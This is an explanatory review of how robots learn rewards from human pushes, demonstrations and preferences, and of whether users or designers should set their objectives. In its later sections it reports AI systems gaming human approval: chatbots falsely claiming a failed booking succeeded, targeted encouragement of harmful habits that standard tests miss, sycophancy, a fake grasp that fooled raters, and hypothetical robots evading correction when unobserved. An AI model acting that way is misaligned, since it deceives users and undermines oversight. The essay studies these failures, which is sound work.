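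The robot also needs a reference for judging whether a value of β is low. The researchers collected pushes whose purpose they knew and recorded the β estimates for those the robot's features could explain and those they could not. From these records, the robot calculates the probability that a new push concerns a feature it has, and multiplies its ordinary update by that probability. If the ordinary update would add 0.3 to the weight on height and the probability is 5 percent, the robot adds 0.015.

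What the robot should do next depends on the job. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot carrying something jointly with a person might stop and ask for clarification, while one doing a chore nearby might ignore the push and carry on. In the laptop example, carrying on is the worse choice because the robot still moves the cup over the keyboard, even though it avoids learning something false about height.

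### Tests with people

In the demonstration experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it had low confidence in every reward it could consider.

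Twelve other people took part in the main study of corrections. The arm carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and each participant corrected one version of the robot that used the confidence estimate and one that did not. The two versions did equally well when the robot had the relevant feature. When the feature was missing, the version with the estimate ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour because it disturbed fewer things that were already right. Participants noticed that they had less unintended learning to undo with this version, but they did not rate it any higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, since a robot that disregards a push still doesn't make the correction the person intended.

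The robot can fail to detect a missing feature when a known feature happens to change along with it. In another test, the researchers had people start from a different position beside the arm and again asked them to keep the cup away from their bodies. Some of the resulting paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that those people were protecting the laptop.

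The opposite error also occurred. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance at every point on the path, so the ideal demonstration would lower the cup to the table immediately and then slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually. Although the robot had the relevant feature, their demonstrations looked like poor attempts to optimise it, and the robot identified the right reward clearly only after combining all 12.

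Low confidence can mean a missing feature, a clumsy person or a bad model of how people choose, and the robot can't tell which. Bobu and colleagues consider the reverse problem, where the robot is confident even though its objective lacks something, more fundamental. The more rewards a robot can consider, the more likely one of them will fit any single push, and a very flexible robot may need a large and varied set of examples to rule out every wrong explanation. Someone who grabs the robot's arm to save a laptop supplies only one. If she is out when the robot moves the cup across the table, there is no push to explain, so the robot's confidence never drops.

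### Teaching a missing feature

A robot that has noticed that its objective lacks something still has to learn what is missing. It could ask for demonstrations of the whole task and learn a new reward from raw measurements, such as the positions of its joints and of the objects around it. But a demonstration reflects both which things matter and how to trade them off, and many different rewards may explain it. A user who steers the robot around a laptop might be protecting the laptop or might like curved paths.

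In Feature Expansive Reward Learning, Bobu and colleagues split the teaching into two steps. When the robot's confidence falls below a threshold, it asks the person to teach only the missing feature, using demonstrations called feature traces. For each trace, she moves the arm to a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, and guides it to where the feature is weak, stopping once she is comfortable with the distance. She gives about ten traces, in different directions and from different heights.

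She never has to put a number on anything, because the order of the positions is enough. The robot assumes that each position on a trace has more of the feature than the positions after it, and trains a small neural network φ to agree, with the model

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

The model is probabilistic, so a wobble in her hand doesn't ruin what the robot learns. The robot also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. A trace in the experiments had 39 positions on average, which gives 741 pairs to compare. Ten traces of that length would give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 that match the starts of two traces or their ends.

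The robot then adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of zero and returns to the push it couldn't explain. Because the push changed this feature, the robot can now update the feature's weight in the usual way and plan a new path.

#### Results against raw demonstrations

The researchers compared this with a neural network that learned its reward from demonstrations of the whole task. In each of three tasks, both methods already had two features and lacked a third. The missing feature was distance from the laptop in one task, distance from the table in another, and in the last a sense of personal space that matters more in front of a person than beside them. An expert supplied the lessons. The demonstrations averaged 61 positions, longer than the traces, so the neural network had more data.

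Rewards learned with feature traces were more accurate than those learned from demonstrations at every amount of data. They also kept improving as the expert provided more data, while the rewards learned from demonstrations showed no such trend and varied a lot with the particular demonstrations. The robot also planned better paths with the trace-based rewards across 100 random pairs of start and end points.

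Next, 12 people who didn't know the method taught the same three features to a simulated arm. They dragged the arm with a cursor because the pandemic ruled out an in-person study. Their features were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. The final rewards built from these features were still more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, although experts supplied the corrections that set the weights.

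In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of the work, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case of a robot that starts with no features. Learning each feature separately still worked better most of the time, but the advantage was less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

All 12 novices had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. A user who grabs the arm on impulse has to work out what the robot is missing. If it is something like comfort, she may not know where to start a trace. The robot's raw measurements also have to include the laptop. In these experiments, the researchers gave the network the positions of the objects in the scene. They had to choose between positions and orientations because the network learned false patterns when it had both. A robot whose camera doesn't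 detect laptops could collect any number of traces and learn only to avoid one spot on the table.

### Matching the person's picture of the task

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) treats the missing laptop feature as one case of a wider problem, a mismatch between human and robot representations. A representation is what a person or robot extracts from observations to do a task. The user looks at the table and sees a cup, an edge and an expensive laptop, while the robot has heights and angles. Most methods of learning from people assume that the two representations match. If they don't, a robot that copies a user's actions, or infers a reward from them, can go wrong before it has learned anything about her preferences.

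They define how well two representations match as

alignment = −(smallest total squared error) − λ × (number of features)

The error is the total difference, over all situations, between the person's features and the best linear estimate of them from the robot's features. λ is the penalty for each extra feature, included because irrelevant features lead robots to learn coincidences.

A cup has the same height and tilt at two moments, but it is above the laptop in the first and beside it in the second. The person scores these moments 1 and 0. A robot that measures only height and tilt must give both the same score. Its best option is 0.5 for each, which gives a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. More training on those two features cannot reduce this error. Adding a laptop feature brings it to zero, and improves alignment if λ is below 0.5.

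A review of more than 100 papers concluded that more structure in a representation brings better alignment but always requires more effort from people. Raw camera images can show a laptop, but a robot may need an impractical number of examples to learn that the laptop matters. A list of features is easy to learn from and inspect, but it is "useful only if correct". In one comparison the review cites, features that people taught one at a time produced a third of the error that raw measurements did, but this advantage disappeared when the teaching was noisy.

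The definition is more useful for diagnosis than for building robots. Nobody can observe the representation in a user's head, and Bobu and colleagues offer no practical way to solve the equation. Their one practical conclusion is that robots should ask people about representations directly and not only about tasks.

### Features the demonstrations neglected

A robot may have a feature for distance from a laptop and still learn nothing about how much weight to give it. Showing a robot arm how to carry coffee is demanding, and someone concentrating on keeping the cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) call such a feature underspecified and propose a way for the robot to find it in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

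They give each feature its own β, which stands for how much attention the demonstrator paid to it:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

Each β appears only multiplied by its weight. The product is zero if the user cares a lot about the laptop but paid no attention to it, and also if she paid attention to it but doesn't care about it. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, so the robot can't tell from them which is true.

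The robot can, however, work out where to ask by looking for features that stay steady in a user's demonstrations, because people keep a feature steady when they are trying to control it.

| Feature | Values in the five demonstrations | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tilt (degrees) | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.3 |
| Distance from laptop (cm) | 5, 40, 15, 60, 30 | 462.5 |

The variance is the sum of squared differences from the average, divided by one less than the number of demonstrations. The two variances have different units, so the robot can't compare them directly. Instead, it compares each with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either controlled that feature or ignored it. Suppose a variance of 462.5 is 9 times as likely if the demonstrator ignored the laptop, and a variance of 0.3 is 9 times as likely if she controlled the tilt. If all four combinations of ignoring or controlling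 each feature were equally likely initially, the probability that she ignored only the laptop is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that focus on that distance. It learns how to handle this from the new demonstrations and everything else from the original ones.

The test misses features that never vary during the lessons. The user hasn't taught the robot about these features either, but the test counts their low variance as a sign of careful control. If the laptop stands in the same far corner throughout, and every path passes it at the same distance, the robot may conclude that the user has taught it everything it needs to know about laptops.

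#### The May study

In May 2026, the researchers reported a study in which 12 people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. The robot asked for demonstrations either without comment, after showing the path it would take, or after naming the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured the change in true reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best test paths.

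| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its path | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better, but the gain was small and came mostly from how the robot used the demonstrations. When the robot treated all demonstrations alike, naming the feature gave −0.017, no better than saying nothing. When it focused on the neglected feature in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. So naming the feature in the question helped mainly because the robot could then interpret the answer as being about that feature.

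People who watched the robot's path often misjudged which feature was the problem, which suggests that seeing a robot misbehave isn't enough to know what it lacks. Naming the feature didn't reduce their workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred seeing the path and two preferred no guidance. The question was also ambiguous. Given "distance to the laptop", some participants kept as far away as possible, while others moved closer to show a safe distance.

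### Choosing between paths instead

A person who neglected a feature because demonstrating was hard may not do much better on a second attempt. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues therefore had the robot show the person two paths and ask which one they preferred. The robot uses the same variance test to decide what to ask about and to correct what it has already learned. It keeps its conclusions about well-taught features, erases those about neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero.

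Erasing a belief helps because careless demonstrations can persuade the robot that the laptop doesn't matter. Suppose they have left it only 5 percent sure that the laptop matters, and each answer to its questions multiplies the odds by 7.4. One answer raises the probability to 28 percent and a second to 74 percent. If the robot first resets the probability to 50 percent, one answer raises it to 88 percent. The reset also affects which questions the robot asks. It asks about the pair of paths it expects to learn most from, and after the reset these tend to be paths that differ in their distance from the laptop.

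In simulations of a coffee task and a task with a sharp utensil near a stove, this method beat standard preference learning by 13.0 percent on average after five questions and by 11.3 percent after ten. The largest advantage, 30.8 percent, came after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. If the robot wrongly marked a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

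Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two versions of the coffee task. The corrected beliefs and an explanation naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains. Explanations also made the questions easier and lowered the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Some participants disliked the explanations, and one wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The simulations support that worry. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, simulated users who attended to that feature alone improved the reward at first and then made it worse, because their answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

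The method depends on the robot's diagnosis, but neither user study tests it. The researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis and told participants at the start to keep the mug upright, close to the table and away from laptops and people. The studies show that people can answer a well-chosen question, but no one has tested how well the variance test identifies what to ask about when real people give the demonstrations.

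### What isn't on the list

The variance test works only on features the robot already measures. If "distance from the laptop" isn't one of them, the robot can't calculate its variance and will never ask about it. Merker and colleagues state that they assume access to a set of candidate features.

In their experiments, the researchers wrote that set and a language model, GPT-5.2, shortened it. In the coffee task, the model had to separate the four features that mattered from distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. The researchers instructed it to judge what a typical person would consider necessary, keeping a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome and rejecting it if that was unclear. This spares users pointless questions, but it works against anyone whose wishes are unusual. If a user cares about the bowl because it was her grandmother's, the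 May version drops that feature without asking her. The October version takes ten votes from the model and pulls the feature's weight towards zero, more strongly the more votes go against it.

Other methods use language models to write the list. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, a 2026 paper, one copy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro plays the person with a stake in the task and another interviews it about its objectives. The system then discards every objective it can't measure from the robot's observations and turns the rest into code. An aspect of the task can therefore be missing because the model didn't name it or because the robot can't measure it. For example, if the robot couldn't locate laptops, the system would discard any objective about the laptop.

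*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) describes ALGAE, a system that queries a language model repeatedly. Each time, the model suggests a missing feature and the robot learns a weight for it from demonstrations. This gives the model several chances to suggest the laptop. But the researchers used the true features to judge when the task was complete, which no robot in a home could do. They also say that ALGAE works only when the model's assumptions match the behaviour the person wants.

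A user can add a feature to the list herself if she can put the problem into words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses demonstrations to set the weights and spoken or written corrections to revise the features. Saying "Keep the cup away from my laptop" immediately identifies a missing feature that would take ten careful movements to teach through traces. The user still has to notice the problem and describe it correctly, which many people in the May study failed to do after watching the robot's path.

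There is very little evidence on how complete any of these lists are. Bobu and colleagues' view that no list can be complete is plausible but is not a measurement. The language-model experiments compare the models' choices with features that researchers picked beforehand, so they can show that a model recovers a known list but not that the list covers what a household cares about. Even a listed feature may be a poor measure. When Merker and colleagues ran their learned rewards on a real arm carrying a knife, "distance from the stove" meant distance from the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still score well.

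A better test would list the features in the robot's objective before deployment, then record the corrections owners make in their own homes. Situational confidence could be used to estimate roughly what share of those corrections no listed feature explains. That share would include some clumsy pushes. It would miss omissions when a related feature explained the correction, and omissions that caused damage when nobody was there to push the robot.

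## Are users' signals a more reliable guide than a designer's reward?

Suppose the coffee robot can detect laptops and its user is standing beside it. She pushes its arm away from her laptop, and the robot learns a penalty for carrying cups over laptops. That penalty is also a proxy reward, and it has been tested far less than the designer's. It is right only if the robot interpreted the push correctly, and it will protect her phone only if the robot generalises the penalty to phones. A robot that optimises strongly for its user's approval may also find ways to get it without doing what she wants.

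### When a lesson rests on a coincidence

A reward learned from examples can depend on something that merely accompanied good behaviour. Tien, He and colleagues demonstrated this with three simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). One robot had to reach a target, another had to feed a person with a spoon, and the third had to scratch an itch. Each learned its reward from 52,326 pairwise comparisons of trajectories, far more than any user would provide. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so they contained no human error.

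In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The robot could measure the spoon's position relative to the mouth, with positive numbers in front of the mouth and negative numbers behind it. A simplified version of the task shows what went wrong.

| Spoon's position | Reward for being close to the mouth | Reward the robot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cm in front | −30 | −30 |
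| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | −20 | +20 |

The two rewards are identical in front of the face, so comparisons between ordinary attempts can't distinguish them. When the robot optimised the learned reward, it moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
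| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the robots' bad behaviour above the behaviour that succeeded, so poor training didn't cause the failures. Checking the rewards against held-out comparisons didn't reveal the problem either. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the comparisons, some rewards that correctly predicted 99.5 percent of held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others that predicted 98.5 percent.

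The reaching robot behaved worse because it could measure irrelevant things, such as the speed of its own joints. Fast joints happened to coincide slightly with high reward, so it folded its arm and spun. Removing such measurements improved its behaviour drastically. This leaves a user with a trade-off, because a longer list of features is more likely to include one for her laptop but also gives the robot more coincidences to learn.

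Another feeding test favours designers. The robot could see the spoon but not the food on it. With a learned reward, it spilled the food and succeeded in 4 percent of attempts. With the true reward, it succeeded in 99 percent, because the simulator's score still depended on the food the robot couldn't see. A designer with a simulator can score things that the robot's sensors miss. A user's comparisons can reflect those things too, but the robot can't link them to anything it measures.

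These results compare rewards learned from users with the true reward, which no designer has, so they don't show that designers write better rewards than users teach. The robots also stopped learning before they acted. A robot that kept learning could get the missing comparison the first time it moved a spoon past someone's ear and the person pushed its arm away, though a person who needs feeding may not be able to do that.

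### Inferring what the lesson was for

A person who watched someone steer a coffee cup around a laptop would probably keep the cup away from a phone as well. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) try to give robots the same ability. Their method keeps the learned reward fixed and changes how the robot represents new objects when computing that reward.

1. A language model, GPT-4o, compares the user's demonstrations with other paths through the same scenes, such as the shortest ones. It writes down the intention that would explain the difference, for example avoiding liquids near water-sensitive electronics.
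2. When the robot meets a new object, the model decides whether the object matters to that intention. If so, the robot treats it as the matching object from the demonstrations. Otherwise the robot treats it as irrelevant.
3. The robot scores its possible paths with the old reward.

Suppose the user has taught the coffee robot to deduct 2 points for every metre it travels above a laptop, and a tablet now lies where the laptop was. If the robot classes the tablet as irrelevant, the straight path scores −1.2 and beats the detour, which scores −1.6. If it treats the tablet as a laptop, the straight path scores −2.0 and the robot takes the detour.

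Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. A robot arm had to carry a mug, sweep things away from a spill, pack a backpack or put things in a drawer. They measured how often each method picked the path a person with the intended goal would prefer. Their method beat the next best by 20 percent in the backpack and drawer tasks and by 7 percent in the other two. The rival methods matched objects by appearance, by name, or by prompting the language model without the intention. After a lesson about packing a paintbrush, matching by name favoured a toothbrush, and matching by appearance favoured a broomstick. Their method inferred that the intention was to pack art supplies and favoured modelling clay. It also chose suitable objects on a real arm in two of the tasks.

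However, one demonstration usually fits several intentions. Someone who packs a paintbrush may want all the art supplies, including the clay, or only the painting supplies. The language model can choose too broad or too narrow a description, and the method has no measure of confidence that the robot could use to decide when to ask. Amin and colleagues prove that the error in the reward stays small when a new object is similar enough to a familiar one. But the proof measures similarity according to the inferred intention, so it doesn't limit the error if the model infers the wrong one.

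#### Saying it in words

A user can state her intention more directly by speaking. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a method in which a language model edits a robot's list of features in response to a single sentence. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, widen that feature to cover all electronics, and remove an irrelevant one such as distance from a bowl.

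The researchers compared this with three alternatives in small grid worlds, where the robot had to avoid things like hot appliances or lava. The scores below run from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best.

| What the feature list needed | All three edits | Adding only | Removing only | One open-ended request to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
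| A broader feature | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| One feature fewer | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| All three changes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The alternatives performed worst when the robot needed a broader feature. A robot that can only add features must learn about the laptop, the phone and the tablet separately, with a correction for each.

The researchers then gave a simulated arm sequences of five corrections, changing the objects on the table between corrections. With all three edits, the robot learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The alternatives got worse with more corrections because they accumulated irrelevant features and fitted the reward to the objects currently on the table. Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed corrections. They rated the full method significantly higher than the method that only added features on task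 performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended consequences. Compared with the method that removed features, the full method had a clear advantage only on understanding.

The arm's three tasks were keeping coffee away from electronics, a candle away from paper and a bowling ball away from fragile things. Almost everyone shares these preferences, and a designer could have written them into the reward beforehand. The case for user control depends much more on preferences that differ between people, and the researchers say their method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. If a user wants the cup kept away from her grandmother's wooden bowl, the robot may remove the bowl from its list. The method also ignores how strongly she feels, so if she says "even further" from the laptop, the robot does not use those words to learn the size of the penalty.

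There is good evidence that a robot can now apply what a user teaches it to new objects when the user wants what most people want. If her wish is unusual, she will probably have to correct the robot again.

### When the robot misjudges the alternatives

A clumsy push or a demonstration that neglects a feature can mislead a robot. Even a careful choice can mislead it if the robot is wrong about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

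Suppose the robot initially gives equal probability to two cases, that she prefers the flashy packet by 1 point or that she prefers the dull one by 1 point, and β is 1. If it wrongly assumes she saw both packets, one purchase of the flashy one raises the probability that she prefers it to 73 percent, and three purchases raise it to 95 percent. The probability should stay at 50 percent however often she buys it, because she saw only the flashy packet, so each purchase increases the robot's error.

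The error can even reverse what the robot learns. Suppose a person who dislikes lava can think of only two paths, one crossing 8 squares of lava and the other 10, and she demonstrates the 8-square path. The robot starts out unsure whether each lava square is worth −1 or +1 to her, and β is again 1.

| Paths the robot thinks she considered | Probability that she dislikes lava |
| --- | --- |
| 8 and 10 squares of lava (correct) | 88% |
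| 6, 8 and 10 squares | 50% |
| 6 and 8 squares | 12% |

In the last row, the robot leaves out the worse path she rejected and adds a better one she never thought of. Her choice then looks like the worst available, so the robot infers that she likes lava.

Freedman and colleagues measured the regret caused by such mistakes on four grid maps with lava, using simulated people and 24 pairs of option lists for each kind of mistake. Regret here is how much less true reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

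| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's list of her options | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

When the best option was open to the person, mistakes about the rest of her list made almost no difference to the robot's performance on average. She would have made the same choice with either list, so if a pair of lists makes the robot do worse, swapping the two makes it do better by the same amount. The harmful mistake was the one in the last row, where the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. Even there, the robot did no worse in half the cases, but in the worst case it lost 24.7 points.

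They also tested a bias that real people might have. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests a place to finish. The robot interpreted her demonstration as if she had also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. It therefore inferred a badly wrong reward, which lowered the score by 0.67 points.

A user in an armchair by the coffee table might be able to reach only the underside of the robot's arm. She would then push it up, even if she would much rather push it sideways so that the cup goes around the laptop. A robot that assumes she could have pushed in any direction will infer that she prefers the cup to go higher rather than around the laptop.

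Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have many options, since a long list is more likely to include the bad ones they rejected. The robot could also check with the user, and if she does something that is not on its list, it should fall back on safe behaviour. Li and colleagues avoided this kind of error in their study of two arms carrying a grocery bag by specifying that the user could push only one arm at a time. It would be much harder to specify everything that limits a person in her own kitchen.

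This problem doesn't clearly make a designer's reward the more reliable guide, because a robot that treats a written reward as evidence also has to guess which other rewards the designer considered. If the robot follows the written reward literally, it avoids this guess but carries the cup over the laptop.

### When approval becomes the target

Designers' rewards often fail when a robot optimises them hard, and human approval can fail in the same way. An early example is the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). In that project, run by the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind, a person repeatedly watched two short clips and picked the one closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward to these choices, trained on it, and showed the person new clips where it was most uncertain.

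Dharna and colleagues point out that the person saw the hand from only one viewpoint. From there, a fake grasp looked like a real one and took less skill. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so people could judge depth. No one had answered carelessly, and more answers from the same viewpoint would not have helped.

The same project also produced evidence in favour of human feedback. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices that a person made in less than an hour. The researchers then spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant. Feedback also sometimes worked better than the reward supplied with a task. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* adds that a person who keeps giving feedback can spot unwanted behaviour and correct it.

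#### A chatbot that users liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

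Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the users and released it. The experts' judgement was better than the users' ratings in this case, but the company's standard tests had also failed to detect the problem because none measured sycophancy. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

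Ratings were only one of several changes, so the episode can't show how much they contributed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolated their effect by training language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket but the tool failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded.

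In another setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot for support with harmful habits. When only 2 percent of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging those habits, it learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot began to talk users out of travelling instead.

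Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, and they wrote the instructions that made some of them easy to exploit. They argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real people give similar feedback. They also point out that users' ratings are in one way easier to exploit than those of a company's paid raters, because users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation and the model can tailor its tricks to each of them. A model normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on average.

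#### Preferences that the system changes

A system can also raise its ratings by changing what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100 in total over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

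They prove a more general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average rating after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait gets a click immediately and reduces trust only later.

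Carroll and colleagues then compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Using his original preferences can trap him in views he would have outgrown, while using his final ones leaves the system free to change him. The most cautious rule permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would prefer to no action, which in Bob's case means the system can do nothing. None of the eight rules works in all their examples.

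A coffee robot could change its user's habits without planning to. Suppose she gets tired of pushing the arm away and starts keeping her laptop in another room. The corrections stop, and the robot's record looks perfect because she has adapted to it. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) discusses a similar ambiguity in people's moral judgements, which shifted between sessions. Some participants took fewer features into account over time. They may have stopped considering everything, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A robot that observes only their choices can't distinguish between these explanations.

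Asking a user a question can affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form preferences while choosing. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. After choosing, they tend to value the chosen option more, especially if their initial preference was weak. A robot that names "distance to the laptop" and shows two paths may therefore help create the preference it records. Kanwal and Tran want designers to satisfy people's preferences and also to limit how systems influence those preferences over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied closely to a user's past preferences will match her current ones less well as she and her surroundings change, so freezing preferences isn't a solution either.

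#### What transfers to a robot arm

The danger depends on what the robot does with the signal. In Losey and colleagues' method, the robot treats a push as evidence about what the user wants and gets no reward for avoiding pushes, so it can misread her but has no reason to manipulate her. That would change if a manufacturer collected records from many homes and trained its robots to receive as few corrections as possible. A robot could then increase its reward by moving too fast for anyone to stop it, or by saving risky movements for when the owner is out. No study above tested a physical robot trained this way, so this is a prediction from the chatbot experiments.

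Physical work is easier to check in some respects. Spilled coffee on a keyboard is obvious, whereas a traveller doesn't discover a failed booking until they reach the airport. But a robot that tidies while its owner is at work is about as hard to check as the booking chatbot, particularly if it also reports on what it has done. A home robot can also learn which household members rarely object, and the 2 percent result suggests that training on approval could make it treat those people worse.

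### Comparing the two directly

On present evidence, a reward learned from a user describes what she wants no more accurately than a well-tested one from a designer. It is a proxy based on less data, and it can fail through coincidence, misreading or over-optimisation. Its advantage is that she can change it immediately. OpenAI took about three days to begin withdrawing a bad update, even though it was watching closely. A user can stop a robot arm in a second, provided that she is there, sees the problem and hasn't come to accept it.

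The backflip comparison comes closest to a direct test, but it involved one trick in one simulation, and the people who wrote the losing reward also ran the project. A proper test would give professional designers a simulator and several weeks to write one reward for carrying drinks. Perhaps 50 users would each spend half an hour at their own tables teaching an identical robot arm, starting from a reward based only on path length and tilt. Both groups would have the same sensors, features and planner. Beforehand, each user would tell the researchers privately which of her belongings matter and how much, so that the goals would be her own.

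The researchers would then add objects that neither group had seen in development or teaching. Some would be common hazards, such as a phone, and others would matter only to this user. Replicas would stand in for anything a spill could ruin. The arm would run with the designers' reward, with the user's reward, and with a version that starts from the designers' reward and lets the user correct it. Each version would make one trip without interruption and several more with corrections allowed. A week later, the user would judge recordings of the trips. Filming from several angles would help to reveal illusions, and the delay would help to reveal changes of mind.

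The uninterrupted trip would show whose reward is the better guide in a new situation. If the designers' reward did less damage on that trip but the users' rewards did better after a correction or two, users' signals would be useful mainly for repairing a reward, and the combined version should do best. If the users' rewards protected personal belongings even on the first trip, the case for letting users set the objective from the start would be much stronger.

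## Who should have the last word: users, designers or the public?

Even if a robot understood its user perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether it should do everything she wants. Jeon and colleagues might let users take control from designers in home robots, but not in driverless cars. They add that it is unclear how designers' objectives relate to users' objectives, and that nobody has settled how to combine the preferences of everyone a system affects.

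It makes more sense to divide control decision by decision than machine by machine. Homes and cars differ mainly in who bears the risk, but that also varies between decisions about the same machine. A user who teaches her coffee robot to take the short path over her own laptop is risking her own property, but home robots also work near children and visitors. A driver who teaches her car to pass cyclists at half a metre endangers them, though she can choose the cabin temperature without putting anyone at risk.

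### Limits that users cannot change

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot adapting to its main user also collects data about relatives and visitors who never agreed to it. A first-time guest has taught the robot nothing and may not know what it has learned from others. If only the user's preferences count, the guest's safety depends on how much the user cares about it.

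Users may also ask for something dangerous, and current robots can't be relied on to refuse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 test that gave simulated household robots 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous. The robots refused only 5 to 10 percent of the hazardous ones. In a 2025 test, even models that were good at perceiving hazards refused almost no hazardous instructions. Newer models may do better, but a company can't assume that a robot will refuse a dangerous request just because it can recognise one.

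Manufacturers have their own reason to want fixed limits, since they may be held liable for injuries. Liability is a reason to have limits, but it doesn't ensure that the limits are good. A company worried about lawsuits might forbid its robot to carry any hot drinks, which would protect the company more than it helped the people being served.

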